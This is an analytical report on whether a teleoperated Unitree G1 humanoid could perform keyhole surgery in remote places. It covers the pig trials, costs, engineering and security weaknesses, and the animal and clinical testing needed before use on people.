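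Surgery would place heavy demands on a crew of four to six. In a crew of four, an operation would occupy the patient, the operator and an assistant, leaving one person to look after the spacecraft. The patient might then need nursing for weeks. The crew's medical officer may not be a doctor. Khanna and colleagues put the officer's training before a station mission at 40 hours, while Barratt put it at 24 hours in 2018. He thought a crew of six on a long mission should include a physician with some training in simple abdominal surgery, supported by a medical technician. Mission planners may prefer to use the training time for engineering skills that the crew is more likely to need.

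The operations that the 2018 meeting considered most realistic were much smaller than a gallbladder removal: closing wounds, draining abscesses and, in the worst case, amputating a limb. In the meeting's example, an astronaut on the way to Mars has appendicitis that antibiotics only partly cure. The medical officer drains the resulting abscess through a needle, while a humanoid holds the ultrasound probe and helps place the drain. This mainly requires a good ultrasound image and a second pair of steady hands. Campbell said that surgeons would never use the surgical robots of the time to drain an abscess.

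## Is a humanoid the right robot for remote places and spacecraft?

A humanoid is probably not yet the right robot for surgery in any of the places that Yip and Liu named. A small hospital with its own surgical team comes closest, because a cheap robot makes most sense where few operations share the cost. In most other places, the humanoid would fill in only for the missing surgeon at the console, and the site would still lack several other people.

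### Is it lighter, cheaper and easier to install?

UC San Diego's release compares a 60-pound (27 kg) humanoid with specialised systems that weigh about 1,800 pounds (816 kg), need a large team to set up and usually need a refitted operating room. Unitree lists a higher weight for the humanoid, 35 kg, but that is still only about one twenty-third of the weight of the specialised systems. The humanoid folds to 69 by 45 by 30 cm, roughly the size of a large suitcase, so two people could carry it onto a ship or an aircraft.

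That weight covers only the robot. A complete surgical system, such as the Toumai described in *Early clinical experience with the Toumai robotic system in general surgery*, also has a surgeon's console and a video unit. The humanoid needs both too, although in telesurgery the console would be with the surgeon.

The price is less clear. Unitree sells the basic G1 from $13,500 before tax and shipping, but it lists support for customers' own software only for the EDU version, whose price it doesn't publish. The San Diego team relied on its own software, so it almost certainly didn't use the basic model. The Next Web reports that dexterous hands can raise the price above $67,000, and that a da Vinci costs between half a million and several million dollars.

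Newer surgical robots have narrowed the price gap. *Early Postoperative Outcomes with the Toumai® Surgical System for Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* gives prices for the da Vinci Xi and for newer rivals such as the Toumai. *The SSI Mantra*, by Das, reports on a cheaper robot from the Indian company SS Innovations.

| Robot | Price | Running costs | Used on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 to over $67,000 | Unknown for surgery | No |
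| SSi Mantra | Less than a third of a da Vinci's | – | Yes, including remotely |
| Toumai and similar robots | €1–1.5 million | Supplies 20–50% cheaper than a da Vinci's | Yes, Toumai remotely too |
| da Vinci Xi | Over $2.5 million | $150,000–200,000 a year, plus $1,500–3,000 per operation | Yes |

Liang and colleagues caution that humanoids may be cheap partly because their makers have not faced the same regulation and legal liability as the makers of surgical robots. A company that had to pay for clinical trials, medical-grade parts and insurance would pass those costs on to buyers. If those costs raised the price of the $67,000 version tenfold, to $670,000, it would be more expensive than the cheapest da Vinci in The Next Web's range.

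A low price matters most to a hospital with few patients. *Economic impact of robotic liver resection* cites a hospital that spread the cost of a da Vinci over ten years and 260 operations a year. Purchase and maintenance added about $2,157 to each operation. At 26 operations a year, the same robot would add over $21,000 to each. At that rate, a $67,000 humanoid that lasted three years would add about $860. That figure excludes the console, repairs and engineers, and the engineers could easily cost more than the robot.

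The claim about installation is only partly convincing. The humanoid is 45 cm wide, so it can stand in an ordinary operating room, and a surgeon on the team said it fitted the workspace surprisingly well. But it shares a drawback that the release attributes to existing systems, the need for a large team, since surgeons and engineers had to adjust it together before and during both pig operations.

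The humanoid also can't yet use whatever instruments a hospital has on hand, and people who worked on the pig operations asked for compatibility with standard keyhole instruments.

In the *Nature* paper's training exercises, participants found the humanoid's controls less intuitive than the da Vinci's, and the five senior surgeons rated the humanoid's mental demand at 5.4, against 2.0 for the da Vinci Xi. According to the release, controlling a humanoid feels more natural than controlling a specialised system, especially for people without training on one. The results don't support that claim, though familiarity with the da Vinci may explain some of the difference.

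### Could it earn its keep between operations?

Yip argues against buying a separate robot for every task, according to UC San Diego's summary. By that reasoning, a general-purpose robot could be worth having even if it were mediocre at surgery, as long as it did enough other useful work.

The best evidence comes from a 2025 study by Atar and colleagues, in which a teleoperated G1 carried out seven medical tasks on mannequins and training models. The operators wore motion trackers while cameras followed their fingers, and the robot's hands copied them using a set of grips that the researchers had prepared for each tool.

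| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Squeezing a ventilation bag with both hands | 14 of 15 breaths had the right volume |
| Ultrasound-guided injection | 14 of 20 reached the vessel, five of them after a correction |
| Passing a suture needle through a pad | 7 of 16 succeeded |
| Cutting an opening into the windpipe | 3 of 10 succeeded, 4 were too short, 3 damaged other tissue |
| Putting a breathing tube down the throat | A person had to help lift the airway open |
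| Moving a stethoscope over the chest | About 6 seconds per position, but the robot's vibrations masked some of the sound |
| Feeling for a baby's position | Completed the sequence, but the hands sensed pressure poorly |

The robot did best at ventilation, the most repetitive task. Atar and colleagues conclude that it ventilated more consistently than people. That is true on average, but the best of their three human participants matched it on volume. The robot struggled to keep the mask sealed when it held the mask with one hand and squeezed the bag with the other. Squeezing with both hands worked because a person held the mask.

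The robot had trouble with the breathing tube because its arm was too weak. Opening the airway takes about 44 newtons of force, enough to lift 4.5 kg, and Unitree rates the arm for 2 to 3 kg. The robot succeeded in 70 per cent of its injection attempts. Atar and colleagues cite other studies in which experienced doctors succeeded 90 per cent of the time and untrained students 36 per cent.

None of the operators were clinicians, so trained staff might do better. But mannequins lie still and don't bleed, so results with real patients might be worse. The study is good evidence that one robot can hold many different tools, but only weak evidence that it would do the jobs well enough to justify keeping it in a clinic. It also didn't test fetching instruments or cleaning the room, the jobs that the university's release suggests for the time around an operation.

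A surgeon who has worked beside a G1 was interested mainly in robots doing simpler jobs, such as handing over instruments or independently examining patients with a camera. In the cadaver operation that Cho describes, the robot held the camera steadily while the surgeon removed tissue from a sinus, but the surgeon called it "nowhere near the quality" of a human assistant. It pressed too hard on the surrounding tissue, and its camera took up the middle of a narrow passage where the surgeon's instruments needed to go. This is one person's view after one operation, but it agrees with Cho's conclusion that a humanoid is valuable more for its versatility than its precision.

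Any of these jobs would put the robot close to people. Unitree currently tells users to keep a safe distance from it.

### Objections to the humanoid

A hospital that wants telesurgery can already buy a robot designed for operating on people. In January 2025, surgeons used the SSi Mantra for two operations between Gurgaon and Jaipur, 286 km apart, with a delay of 35 to 40 milliseconds, according to The Week's *SSI Mantra unveils mobile tele-surgical unit* (2025). SS Innovations has also built an 11.9-metre telesurgery bus, which cost about 13 million rupees (roughly $150,000) without the robot, according to BioVoice News' *SS Innovations unveils SSI MantraM, India’s first mobile tele-robotic surgery unit*.

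A supporter of humanoids could reply that a bus rated at 18.5 tonnes needs a good road, whereas a G1 could travel in a small aircraft. Nobody has yet shown that the bus can bring surgery to a village. In the first telesurgery from it, which Surgical Robotics Technology reports from a company announcement, the surgeon was in the bus and the patient was in a hospital in Bhopal. Even so, surgeons have used the Mantra to operate on people over a distance, and they have not yet used the humanoid on people or over a distance, so a hospital choosing today should prefer the Mantra. The humanoid's advantage in price and transport will matter only if it remains after the robot has been made safe for patients.

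A humanoid's accuracy and reach are harder to defend. Yip told Oitzman that a humanoid is "a potentially good platform for many things, but an expert at nothing", but argued that it was still accurate enough to finish the operation. That defence is reasonable in a teaching hospital, where a surgeon can take over within seconds, but weaker in a remote clinic, where the delay slows every correction and there may be nobody to take over.

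A larger humanoid would partly solve the reach problem, and Liang and colleagues recommend trying one of human size. But it would probably be heavier and more expensive, so it would lose some of the G1's appeal.

A humanoid's legs contribute very little during an operation. The San Diego robot stood in a harness and its base drifted, while Cho's team strapped their G1 to a chair and used only its upper body. Legs could help the robot walk to the next room or climb stairs, but most hospitals have level floors, where wheels would work. In weightlessness, legs can't hold a robot in place unless they grip something. A pair of arms on a wheeled or bolted base would keep most of the humanoid's usefulness during surgery, including its ability to hold instruments made for people, and couldn't fall on the patient.

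### What else is missing where there is no surgeon?

In 2015 the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery, an international group of surgeons, anaesthetists and other experts, estimated that five billion people could not get safe, affordable surgery and anaesthesia when they needed it. It also estimated that low- and middle-income countries needed 143 million more operations a year. Yip is right that the need is enormous. But a surgeon alone can't provide an operation, so the commission also counted anaesthetists and obstetricians when it measured the shortage of specialists.

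If the console in the pig operations had been in another city, only the surgeon using it could have worked from there. The people who gave the anaesthetic, assisted at the bedside and looked after the robot, including someone trained in keyhole surgery, would still have had to be with the pig. A clinic with all those people would lack a specialist, but it would already have some surgical care.

It would also need supplies. If an artery tears, the patient may need donated blood and open surgery at once. Instruments have to be sterilised between patients. The lights, suction and anaesthetic equipment need electricity, and the robot is a minor part of that load. Judging by Unitree's battery figures, it uses about 200 watts on average, while a small steam steriliser can use well over a kilowatt. Days later, someone has to recognise and treat a bile leak or an infection.

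A robot that removes gallbladders through a trocar would do little for the most urgent part of the shortage. The commission judged whether a hospital could provide essential surgery by whether it could do three operations: a caesarean section, opening the belly in an emergency, and treating a broken bone that has pierced the skin. Surgeons normally do all three without keyhole instruments. Keyhole surgery also requires a camera, a gas supply and usually a general anaesthetic.

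The most interesting argument for a humanoid over a surgical robot is that a general-purpose machine might eventually fill some of the other gaps too, by assisting at the bedside or caring for patients afterwards. The mannequin results don't yet support this. Someone managing an anaesthetic has to be able to open a patient's airway, and the G1 was too weak to do this alone.

Cheaper hardware also doesn't guarantee that hospitals will use it. *Robotic Surgery in Guyana* attributes the lack of surgical robots in poorer countries to high prices, missing distributors, too few operations and unsupportive leadership. When a hospital in Trinidad and Tobago tried a robotic camera arm in 2021, interest soon faded, largely because surgical leaders did not support it. Guyana's surgeons lobbied their government, which paid for an SSi Mantra robot. A low price would remove one obstacle, but a humanoid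 would still need a local distributor who could repair it and surgeons who wanted to use it.

### Rural hospitals, ships, field hospitals and spacecraft

A rural hospital with an operating room, an anaesthetist and a general surgeon is the most promising place to start. In the Ontario service, a distant specialist shared difficult operations with a local surgeon at a similar hospital in North Bay. A rural hospital may have a fast cable connection, and its small number of patients makes a cheap robot attractive. If the robot failed, the local surgeon could finish the operation. A rural clinic with only a nurse or a general doctor would do better to send patients to such a hospital or bring in a visiting team.

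On a **ship**, the humanoid's small size is an advantage, but a rolling deck would make it hard for the robot to balance and keep its instruments on their pivots. The crew would have to fix it to the floor, which would make its legs pointless. A large naval or hospital ship may carry a surgical team that could use help from a distant specialist. A cargo ship normally has neither a surgical team nor an operating room, so advice by video and evacuation are more realistic.

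Easy transport is again the main attraction for a field hospital. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said a mature version of the system could be deployed quickly to field hospitals (Li, 2026, *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery*). Chen expected it to take at least five to ten years to reach operating rooms, where it would first work as a remotely controlled assistant that holds tissue or a camera.

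Even that may be optimistic for the wounded, because they often need open surgery to stop bleeding within minutes, and the San Diego robot repeatedly paused for recalibration. Yip imagines a "massive deployment" after a disaster, but each directly controlled robot occupies a surgeon for the whole operation. Distant surgeons could share the work without travelling, though anaesthetists and blood would still have to reach the site. The robot could free a medic's hands by squeezing a ventilation bag, but a portable ventilator does this more simply.

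The argument for a versatile robot is strongest on a spacecraft, where the crew is tiny and every kilogram has to be useful. But a G1 would weigh about as much as the space station's entire medical supplies, while spaceMIRA, which was built for surgery, weighs about 2 pounds. Launching a humanoid mainly for surgery makes little sense. If a mission were already taking one for maintenance, it would be worth teaching it to hold an ultrasound probe or steady a drain, the sort of work that surgeons and astronauts at the 2018 meeting thought most realistic.

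## What must be fixed in the robot before it can operate on a person?

Before the humanoid could operate on a person, engineers would have to make it fail safely, limit how hard it presses on tissue and find a way to keep it sterile. They would also have to improve its accuracy, steady its pivot points, strengthen and cool its arms, give it more instruments and protect it from hackers. Most of these faults have plausible remedies, but researchers have tested nearly all of those remedies only on other robots, and fixing one fault can make another worse.

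Liu told Cockerill that the humanoid felt like the early days of robotic surgery, with colliding instruments, signal delay and constant repositioning. He expects the team to perfect the technique "exponentially faster" than the makers of the early surgical robots did. That is probably too optimistic, because several of the remaining faults are in the ready-made parts that let the team progress so quickly.

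### Inaccurate instruments

Liang and colleagues blame much of the inaccuracy on instrument dimensions they had to measure by hand. A wrong length produces the same error every time, so this is one of the easier faults to fix. The engineers could move the handle through known positions, record the tip with the motion-capture cameras they already use, and adjust the lengths in the program until its predictions match the recorded positions. Liang and colleagues suggest switching to open-source instruments with well-documented dimensions. Either way, each new type of instrument would need its own model, because the calculation of how the tip bends depends on the tool.

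Errors in locating the trocar are harder to remove because they change during the operation, and they grow along the instrument's shaft. One remedy could be a program that compares the tip's predicted position with its actual position in the surgeon's camera view inside the patient, then corrects the difference. Yip's laboratory did something similar in 2018, when it used video of a da Vinci robot's instruments to draw predicted copies of them in the right place.

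The danger to a patient is that the tip cuts or burns something beside its target. A surgeon can usually see and correct the error, but not when blood or smoke hides the tip. Distance makes each correction slower. If the total delay were 350 milliseconds, three extra corrections would add more than a second and a half to a movement, by Ferrell's figures.

### Pivot points that move

Breathing and heartbeat can move a trocar by a few centimetres, according to *Teleoperation in Robot-assisted MIS with Adaptive RCM via Admittance Control* (2024). If the software doesn't keep up with this movement and the drift of the robot's base, the shaft pushes the body wall sideways.

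A misplaced pivot may already have harmed a patient treated with a da Vinci. *Port site hernia at the robotic arm port* (Ogasa, Nagata and colleagues, 2020) describes a 56-year-old man who developed sudden nausea and abdominal pain four days after prostate surgery. Part of his bowel had slipped into the hole left by an 8 mm port, and he needed an emergency operation to free it. His surgeons suspected that the robot's pivot had been too shallow and had widened the hole.

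The surgeons tested the idea on a model with a clay-like body wall. The robot made a 2.4 cm hole when the pivot was in the right place and a 4.5 cm hole when it was 2 cm too shallow. Clay doesn't spring back as living tissue does, and the surgeons acknowledge that they had also closed the man's wound incompletely. The case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the geometry applies to any robot. If an instrument tilts up to 45 degrees in every direction about a point 2 cm above the wall, it sweeps a circle 4 cm wide at the wall.

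Yang, Al-Zogbi and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorless Remote Center of Motion Misalignment Estimation*, measured the forces on silicone tissue. They found that a pivot more than 20 mm out of place could push hard enough to damage real tissue. They also showed how a robot might detect the problem without extra sensors:

1. The robot moves freely for about 15 minutes while a program learns how much effort its motors need when the instrument touches nothing.
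2. During use, the program subtracts that effort from the measured effort. The remainder is an estimate of the force on the shaft.
3. The program then calculates which pivot error would explain that force.

For errors above 20 mm, the estimate was within 5 mm of the true value. That is accurate enough for an alarm but not for steering. The experiment also kept the instrument's tip away from tissue. In an operation, the program would have to distinguish a push on the shaft from a pull on the gallbladder.

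Nasiri and Wang (2024), in *Admittance Control for Adaptive Remote Center of Motion in Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery*, try to make that distinction with a force sensor at the base of the instrument's drive mechanism. Their program estimates the force at the trocar, excludes forces elsewhere on the shaft, and shifts the pivot to relieve the pressure. They tested this in simulation.

The San Diego team relied on its camera and smoothed the estimated trocar positions to prevent sudden jerks, but a smoothed estimate lags behind the real position. If a trocar moved back and forth over 1 cm, 12 times a minute, and the estimate were half a second late, the pivot would be up to 3 mm out of place. The program's estimate of the tip could then be 9 mm out if a third of the shaft were outside the body. Less smoothing would reduce the lag but let through more of the camera's errors. A program that learned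 the ventilator's rhythm could predict the next breath and avoid some of this compromise.

Cameras have tracked breathing well in spinal surgery. Huber, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Localising under the drape*, put certified stickers on a living pig's back, tracked them with a small two-lens camera, and used the measurements to adjust a robot that was drilling into the spine. The estimates of breathing motion were accurate to within a millimetre. The camera located the reference sticker 96.6 per cent of the time, while a conventional infrared system detected its own marker only 77.3 per cent of the time because the surgeon kept blocking the view. The result is encouraging for keyhole surgery but not conclusive, because the test used only one pig and a spine is stiffer than an inflated belly.

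Those researchers also clamped their robot to the operating table. Clamping the humanoid the same way would probably be the easiest improvement, because it would remove most of the base's drift and the software would then only have to track the patient's movement.

According to UC San Diego, Liu said that early surgical robots also needed repeated recalibration and that this would probably improve with time. The comparison is imperfect because the humanoid lacks the da Vinci's mechanical pivot, a tradeoff for being general-purpose.

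During the pig operations, the team stopped to recalibrate when drift was large, the picture was poor, or an instrument behaved unexpectedly. It held the instruments still during these pauses and checked the system before continuing. In telesurgery, somebody at the bedside would have to do this work, and a distant surgeon might not notice the base slipping until the instruments began to miss their targets. The robot would need to measure its own drift, warn the bedside and remote teams, and recalibrate without an engineer.

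### Weak arms and hot motors

When the humanoid runs out of reach or strength, the surgeon can lose a good angle or let go of tissue at a bad moment. The team then has to move the robot, which takes minutes. A larger humanoid would reach further, but longer arms need stronger motors to hold the same instrument steady, and stronger motors can do more damage if the controls fail.

Heat is the more dangerous problem because it can stop the robot suddenly. The best account of this happening to a G1 is in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, by Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), who entered one in races in Beijing in August 2026. Before they modified the robot, its over-temperature protection stopped the motors after about 50 metres of running, and it fell.

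The researchers attached metal plates to carry heat away from the leg motors and trained the robot to run with less effort at the hips. They also wrote a program that slowed the robot when its motor electronics passed 120°C and stopped it at 127°C, below the 130°C at which the motors cut out. With these changes, the robot finished a 1,500-metre race in under eight minutes, and the temperature peaked at 119°C.

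Surgery is gentler on the motors than running and uses the arms instead of the legs, but it lasts much longer, and a motor heats up even when it is holding a weight still. If an arm motor cut out during an operation, the arm could sag with an instrument inside the patient unless a brake held it. A surgical version of the temperature program would therefore have to warn the surgeon early enough to release the tissue and withdraw the instrument. In telesurgery, the warning would have to appear on the console, because the surgeon can't feel the heat or hear the fans.

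Better arms are being developed. *RAIPAL* (2026) describes a humanoid arm designed around how much heat its motors can shed. In a test, a robot moved a 5 kg disc with each arm for 25 minutes, through positions that included the hardest for each joint. Each disc was about twice the load that Unitree lists for a G1 arm. But the first pig operation took 56 minutes of console time, and an arm that lifts well may not be precise enough for surgery.

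### Missing instruments

The humanoid would need more than a new adapter to use a clip applier. The motor-driven fingers on its mount were made to work a grasper, but a clip applier must be squeezed firmly and completely, because a half-closed clip can slip off and let bile or blood leak. Some clip appliers also need reloading after each clip. The engineers would have to build a stronger mount, model the new tool's dimensions, and check that every clip had closed fully.

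Changing instruments typically took at least three minutes in the pig operations, which would be too slow in an emergency. If an artery started to bleed, someone at the bedside would have to control the bleeding by hand long before the robot was ready.

Because of this fault, a clinic with nobody trained to apply the clips could not safely begin the operation remotely, however good its connection was.

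### Keeping the robot sterile

The San Diego team put gloves over the robot's arms, which was acceptable for an experiment on pigs that did not have to recover. In a patient, bacteria from the robot could infect the wound or the belly. Liang and colleagues explain that in human surgery, every part that touches the operative field must be sterilised with hot pressurised steam in an autoclave. Staff must also cover the equipment with drapes. Today's commercial humanoids have no parts that can go into an autoclave.

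Hospitals already cover the arms of surgical robots with sterile drapes and attach sterile instruments to them. The same approach could work for a humanoid, with a washable or disposable mount between the covered hand and the instrument, so the whole robot wouldn't need to be sterile. The marker boards on the trocars would also have to be sterile.

The humanoid has to see those markers with the camera in its head, and the plastic drape can blur or block the view. A tight drape can also tug on a moving joint. Liang and colleagues suggest transparent drapes but have not tested them. Mounting a separate camera near the table might be simpler.

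Huber and colleagues developed a method that could help such a camera find the robot under its cover. They trained an AI system on 1.43 million images to recognise the outline of a draped robot arm, then matched the outline to a computer model of the arm. The method located the robot's base to within 4 mm from 2.6 metres away. For the humanoid, an error of that size in the trocar's position relative to the robot could become 12 mm at the instrument's tip. The method would probably help a humanoid avoid collisions with people and equipment before it was accurate enough to guide an instrument. It would also need new training images, because a humanoid is shaped differently from the industrial-style arms in the study.

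A full drape would probably trap heat as well, so engineers would have to test the robot's cooling with its sterile cover on.

Every recalibration also risks contamination, because a sleeve or an uncovered part can touch something sterile when somebody reaches over the patient to move the robot. A small remote clinic might have neither the spare drapes nor the staff to deal with this repeatedly.

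### How hard does the robot press?

The clearest warning about force comes from Johns Hopkins University, where Cho and colleagues had a G1 hold the camera during a sphenoidectomy on a cadaver. In this sinus operation, the surgeon works through the nose to open a cavity deep in the skull. A surgeon with more than 15 years of experience in this kind of surgery used the instruments by hand, while a trained researcher controlled the robot's arm with a virtual-reality headset and handheld controllers.

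The surgeon saw distortions in the picture that indicated the robot was pressing hard on its surroundings, and said such pressure would put a living patient at risk. The researcher controlling the robot could not feel the pressure and ease off, as a human assistant can, because the controls had no force feedback.

Cho's team doesn't commit to a cause, which could be the robot, the controls or the operator's inexperience. The study shows that an operator can press too hard without realising it, and in nasal surgery the eyes and brain are very close. It doesn't show how often a humanoid would press too hard, since nobody measured the force and the evidence comes from one cadaver and a 30-minute interview with one surgeon.

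The San Diego humanoid has a similar weakness, since Liang and colleagues describe no force sensor on its instruments and no force feedback at the console. The surgeon had to judge force by watching the tissue stretch. That works better with a soft gallbladder in view than with an instrument shaft pressing on the body wall off camera.

Cho's team proposes force feedback, automatic force control, and studies of training. For telesurgery, automatic control is the best place to start, because delay can make force feedback unstable, but a force limit that runs beside the patient has no network delay. Huber and colleagues controlled force this way in their spine experiments, using a force sensor between the robot's arm and the drill to regulate contact.

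Choosing the force limit would still be difficult, because lifting a heavy gallbladder can take more force than tearing a small vein. The surgeon might need a lower limit near delicate tissue and a way to exceed it deliberately.

### What if the connection drops while the robot holds tissue?

The surgeon at Johns Hopkins told Cho's team that "an elegant way to abort the operation is the most important aspect," and asked for a warning before any fault and a controlled exit from the patient.

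Withdrawing at once is reasonable for a robot holding a camera in the nose, where it blocks the surgeon's way, but it would be dangerous for a robot that is gripping tissue. If the arm withdrew with its jaws closed, it could tear the gallbladder or pull a vessel off the liver. If it opened its jaws first, it could release an artery that the surgeon was pinching shut.

There seems to be no published test of how a humanoid should respond to a lost connection during surgery. The safest first response depends on what the instrument is doing:

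| When the link drops, the instrument is | Safest first response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting or sealing with electric current | Switch off the current and stop | Continued heat could burn through a duct or bowel |
| Gripping tissue | Keep the grip, and ease the pull if the force rises | Letting go could restart bleeding, and pulling could tear |
| Holding the camera | Stay still and keep the picture on a bedside screen | The bedside team needs to see |
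| Touching nothing | Stop, then withdraw if the bedside team asks | A sudden movement could hit something outside the view |

When the arm stays still, it must stay still relative to the patient. If it held a fixed position in the room while the patient kept breathing, its grip would tug on the tissue with every breath. This is another reason to run the program that follows the trocar on a computer beside the robot.

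Restoring a lost connection is also risky. Suppose the surgeon's hand drifts 5 cm during the break, and the instrument is set to move a fifth as far as the hand. If the controls reconnected immediately, the tip would jump 1 cm. The robot should ignore the hand controllers until the surgeon has seen a live picture and pressed a pedal to reconnect them.

If neither the main link nor a backup line returned within a set time, the bedside surgeon would take over. They would check the picture, secure any bleeding, open the instrument's jaws and then let the robot withdraw the instrument straight along its shaft, to avoid pushing sideways on the body wall. With a quick-release mount, the surgeon could instead detach the hand-held instrument from the robot and keep holding the tissue with it.

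The robot needs mechanical safeguards against a loss of power. Many industrial machines have an emergency stop that cuts the motors, but a standing humanoid without power can fall, possibly onto the patient. The robot would need brakes in its arms, a fixed base and a battery that lasts long enough to withdraw the instruments from the patient under control. Engineers could test these safeguards cheaply by cutting the connection and the power hundreds of times while the robot held animal tissue on a bench.

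### Could somebody else take control?

Researchers have found serious security weaknesses in Unitree's robots more than once. In April 2025, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reported a hidden way to access an older model. Unitree replied that its newer models and its humanoids had a more secure design and were not affected.

In September 2025, researchers disclosed another flaw, which let someone within wireless range take complete control of several Unitree models, including the G1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the researchers had contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon.

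Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, found both sophisticated defences and critical weaknesses in the G1. He also told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree robots sent data to servers in China without disclosure, and that the data could include sound and pictures. In an operating room, this could expose a patient's private information. Mayoral-Vilches has a commercial interest because he founded a company that sells robot security, but other researchers have independently found serious flaws.

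The most recent findings date from August 2026. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme again gained full control of a G1 from nearby and showed that one compromised robot could attack another. An intruder could switch off safety checks such as collision detection. Laflamme tested the attack between robots on only two machines in one room, so it is unclear how far it would spread. Unitree responded much better this time. It fixed the part of the problem in its online service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, but the flaws in the robot's own software are harder to fix.

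The worst case for a patient is an instrument that moves when the surgeon hasn't moved it. An intruder who stopped the robot while the patient was bleeding could also cause harm. An intruder may be able to disable the robot's own safety checks, so the force limit and emergency stop should run on separate equipment that the robot's software can't change.

Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to keep Unitree robots on isolated networks and turn off their Bluetooth. A hospital could do this when the console is in the same room. Full isolation is impossible in telesurgery because commands have to come from outside the network. As a compromise, the hospital could connect the robot by cable to one secure computer at the bedside and let only that computer communicate with the surgeon's console.

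That computer would have to check that each command came from the right console and that nobody had altered, repeated or delayed it. Encryption alone hides a message's contents but doesn't prove who sent it. The San Diego console uses ROS 2, a common system for passing messages between parts of a robot, which can both encrypt messages and check their origin. Developers have to turn these features on, though, and Liang and colleagues don't mention doing so. Leaving them off would have been a minor risk in a supervised laboratory, but it would be a serious one on a public network. If a command failed the check, the robot should respond as it would to a lost connection.

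Security concerns may also limit which robots American researchers can buy. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment in the United States, added foreign-made humanoids to its list of equipment it considers a security risk. According to Ma (2026), *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, Unitree says its main existing products remain authorised, but its future models might not be able to enter the American market. The restriction is therefore narrower than the headline of Constantin (2026), *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*, suggests. The San Diego team could keep working with the G1, but might have to find another manufacturer for the larger, stronger humanoid it needs.

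## What trials, approvals and staff would a first operation on a person need?

Before using the humanoid on a person, the team would have to operate on more animals and keep them alive afterwards, practise on human cadavers, and get permission from a regulator and an ethics committee. In the first operations, the console should be in the same room as the patient, with an anaesthetist at the table and a surgeon beside them who can finish the operation by hand. Remote control should come later, and even then current recommendations call for a surgeon at the patient's hospital.

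### How much can two operations prove?

Neither pig had a major complication during surgery. If every operation had the same chance p of a serious failure, the chance of seeing none in n operations would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Operations without a serious failure | The true failure rate could be as high as |
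|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single failure along the way would raise the number needed for the 1 per cent limit from 300 to about 470.

Even a 1 per cent rate would be too high for some kinds of harm. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly three to five of every 1,000 ordinary keyhole gallbladder removals. Showing that the humanoid did no worse would take between 600 and 1,000 operations without such an injury. A trial before approval is unlikely to be that large, so hospitals would have to keep counting these injuries after approval.

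Nobody should operate on 300 pigs to improve the figure. The formula assumes that the robot stays the same, but the engineers will rightly keep changing it, and they can test many dangerous faults without an animal. If they cut the connection 3,000 times in bench tests and the arm responded safely every time, the rate of unsafe responses would probably be below 0.1 per cent.

### From pigs to patients

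Surgical researchers published the IDEAL framework in 2009 as a guide to testing new operations. It is named after its stages, which are idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. A later version for devices adds a stage 0 for laboratory and animal work. The framework takes into account that surgeons improve with practice and keep adjusting their technique. A randomised trial that starts too early may test a method that surgeons have abandoned by the time the results appear.

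The last column of this table is one reasonable plan for the humanoid. IDEAL doesn't set the numbers.

| Stage | Question | Possible study |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Preclinical | Is it safe enough to try? | Bench tests, cadavers, 20 to 30 pigs that survive surgery |
| 1: Idea | Can surgeons do it in a person? | A few patients, with the console in the room |
| 2a: Development | What still needs changing? | About 30 patients at one or two hospitals |
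| 2b: Exploration | Can other surgeons do it too? | 100 or more patients at several hospitals |
| 3: Assessment | How does it compare with existing surgery? | Randomised trial |
| 4: Long-term study | Does it cause rare or late harm? | A register of every operation |

The San Diego study covers only a small part of stage 0, because the researchers followed the pigs only to the end of surgery. In a larger series, they could keep the animals for a month, watch for fever and jaundice, and then examine the bile duct for leaks or narrowing. If one pig in ten developed a leak, a series of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one leak, compared with 19 per cent for a series of two. Several surgeons should take part, and they should operate on some of the pigs with a da Vinci robot or by hand for comparison.

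The team needs to know whether the robot's short arms can reach the gallbladder in adults of different sizes. Tests on cadavers would help answer this, and tests on pigs can't. But cadavers don't bleed or breathe, so they can't replace live animals.

Makers of other surgical robots have started with few patients. Rajappa and colleagues mention a five-patient clinical trial of the SSi Mantra's two-console system, and surgeons used the small MIRA robot in 30 operations before the FDA authorised it. Five successes in a row justify a larger trial but not routine use, because the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent.

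Operating over a long distance should count as a new procedure and go through the stages again from the first patient. If the team introduced the humanoid and the long-distance link together and an operation went badly, it would be hard to tell which had caused the problem.

### When should the team stop?

Researchers running a first study on people need to write stopping rules before they start, so that enthusiasm doesn't influence the decision to stop. In 2021 the FDA advised researchers studying surgical robots in breast cancer to include such rules and report to the agency regularly, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA warns over use of robotically assisted surgical devices*.

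A study of the humanoid should stop at once if an instrument moves without a command, the main bile duct or a large vessel is injured, or the bedside team can't remove an arm. The rule for conversions should be looser, because a careful surgeon should feel free to give up on the robot early. Suppose the study paused if the robot caused two conversions in the first ten operations. If the robot caused conversions in 5 per cent of operations on average, the study would pause needlessly about 9 per cent of the time. If the rate were 30 per cent, it would pause 85 per cent of the time.

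Gallbladder removal is an awkward choice for the first patients. Surgeons know what a good one looks like, so faults are easy to spot, but the patient could have ordinary keyhole surgery, which is safe and quick. Using the humanoid would add risk without benefiting the patient. It would be fairer to begin with a job that the surgeon can take over immediately, such as holding the camera while people do the operation. Yip proposed something similar in 2025.

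### Permission in the United States

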